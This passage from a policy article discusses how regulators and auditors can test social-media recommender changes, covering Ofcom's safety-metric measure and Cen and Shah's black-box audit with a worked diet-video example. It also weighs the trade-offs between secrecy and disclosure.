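Scott and Jahangir trace four topics through the reports of 12 services: the guidelines on minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. None of these topics covers how companies test a new ranking policy or what creators do in response, so the analysis isn't evidence that the companies ran no such tests. Tech Policy Press, which published the analysis, has put the reports in a library where anyone can search for terms such as "simulation", "A/B test" and "creators". The search matches exact words, so a search for "A/B test" would miss a report that calls these tests "online experiments". To judge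 a test mentioned in a report, a reader would also need to know which policies the company compared, on whom, for how long and with what result.

### Safety metrics in British tests

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, is more specific about testing. Its December 2024 codes of practice on illegal content include a measure for services that already test recommender changes on their users and have a medium or high risk of at least two listed kinds of illegal content. During tests, these services should collect safety metrics that show whether the new version is likely to expose people to more illegal content. Services can depart from the codes if they meet their legal duties in another way.

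The measure adds little work, because the company is already running the test and only has to record more outcomes. It gives the engineers who choose between two versions a reason to look at more than clicks and viewing time. But it doesn't require companies to test, so a company that releases its changes untested would collect no metrics. It also covers only illegal content, which excludes the diet videos in the TikTok case. And like other results from tests on a small share of users, the metrics would reveal little about the illegal or borderline posts that creators might make after a full launch.

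### A test that doesn't need the code

An outside auditor can learn a lot without seeing how a recommender works. Officials in the TikTok case obtained internal documents and data, but one of them said the testing didn't need the exact algorithm. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) provides a formal method for this kind of black-box test, in which the auditor gives the recommender inputs and observes the resulting feeds.

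The audit works for rules of the form "the recommender should behave similarly for input x and input x′". The inputs can describe two invented users who differ in only one respect, so the auditor needs no personal data. In one of Cen and Shah's examples, left-leaning and right-leaning users should see similar articles with medical advice on COVID-19.

The "not interested" button could have such a rule. Suppose user x has never watched a diet video, while user x′ is otherwise identical but has watched ten and then pressed "not interested" on each. The rule is that their feeds should contain similar shares of diet videos. The auditor would proceed as follows:

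1. Request a feed of m videos for each user.
2. Estimate the numbers that describe how the recommender chose each feed. Here, one number is enough: the share of diet videos.
3. Measure the gap between the two estimates, allowing for the variation that chance would cause.
4. Compare the result with a limit that depends on m and on ε, the rate of false alarms that the auditor is willing to accept.

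With ε at 5%, the recommender fails if

(share for x′ − share for x)² ÷ [share for x × (1 − share for x)] ≥ 2 × 3.84 ÷ m

If 10 of 100 videos are about diets for user x and 20 of 100 for user x′, the left side is 0.111 and the limit is 0.077, so the recommender fails. If x′ gets 15, the left side is only 0.028 and the recommender passes. With feeds of 1,000 videos, the limit drops to 0.0077, and a gap between 10% and 15% is enough to fail. To compare several features of the feeds at once, the auditor uses the full formula:

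(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ I(θ̃) (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

Here θ̃ and θ̃′ are the lists of r estimated numbers for the two feeds, and I(θ̃), the Fisher information, measures how precisely those numbers can be estimated from a feed. The last term comes from the chi-squared distribution and equals 3.84 when r is 1 and ε is 5%.

Cen and Shah prove that, for long feeds, the test wrongly flags a compliant recommender with probability at most ε. When a single number describes the feeds, the test also detects violations as often as any unbiased test could. The difference between x and x′ can influence the two users' later decisions only through their feeds, so if the feeds are hard to tell apart, the decisions will be too. This holds for any decision, from where to eat to how to vote, even though the auditor never observes users' decisions.

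An auditor who checks many pairs of users has to allow for false alarms. With 200 pairs and ε at 5%, a compliant recommender would fail about ten. Cen and Shah let the auditor tolerate a set share of failures, such as 10% of pairs.

The proof assumes that the recommender draws each video independently, but real feeds often don't work that way. Dispersion, for example, makes a second diet video less likely after the first. The test also checks only whether two feeds are similar, not whether they are good for anyone. Cen and Shah find that a platform can comply without losing much, and that the test gives it an incentive to show more varied content. In the diet example, that incentive could lead the platform to show more diet videos to everybody, because the divisor in the formula is largest when half the videos are about diets, and a larger divisor makes the test easier to pass. The auditor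 would need a second rule to limit the total number of diet videos.

An auditor could run the test on a new policy before release if the platform provided an interface to the policy. The result would show how the policy treats today's videos. Cen and Shah count the available content among the recommender's inputs, so the auditor could also run the test again on the mix of videos that a model of creators predicts, though that result would be only as reliable as the model.

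### Secrecy, cost and gaming

Cen and Shah note that companies often resist giving auditors full access to their algorithms. Companies have trade secrets to protect from competitors, and people who know the formula can exploit it, as the reply fishing on X shows. Commission officials made a similar argument about their own tools, telling journalists they had to keep specific test methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them.

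Another objection is that a platform that makes changes constantly can't run a long experiment with separate groups of creators for each one. By the Snap researchers' estimate, a realistic test would need nearly half of all creators and viewers in each group. Requiring one for every new weight would stop most changes, including improvements to safety. The word "critical" in Article 34 helps by limiting the duty to changes that might justify such a large test.

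Secrecy also has drawbacks. Isola argues that TikTok's report lacks detail, which makes it hard to judge whether the platform's safeguards are proportionate or effective. Creators put effort into guessing what the algorithm rewards, and the clickbait model of Immorlica and colleagues suggests that some of that effort would otherwise go into quality.

Article 40 already lets regulators require a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender, and approved researchers can apply for internal data to study systemic risks. Access doesn't always work in practice. Bot Mutiny reports that in October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access even to public data.

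The argument that disclosure helps creators game the system is strongest for exact weights and detection rules, and much weaker for results. A creator who learns that a change increased runs of diet videos by 3%, or reduced uploads by small channels by 2%, does not learn how to get more views. A platform could send its forecast to the regulator before a launch and publish it a few months later beside the measured outcome. This would prevent the platform from adjusting the forecast after seeing what creators did, without requiring it to reveal the formula.
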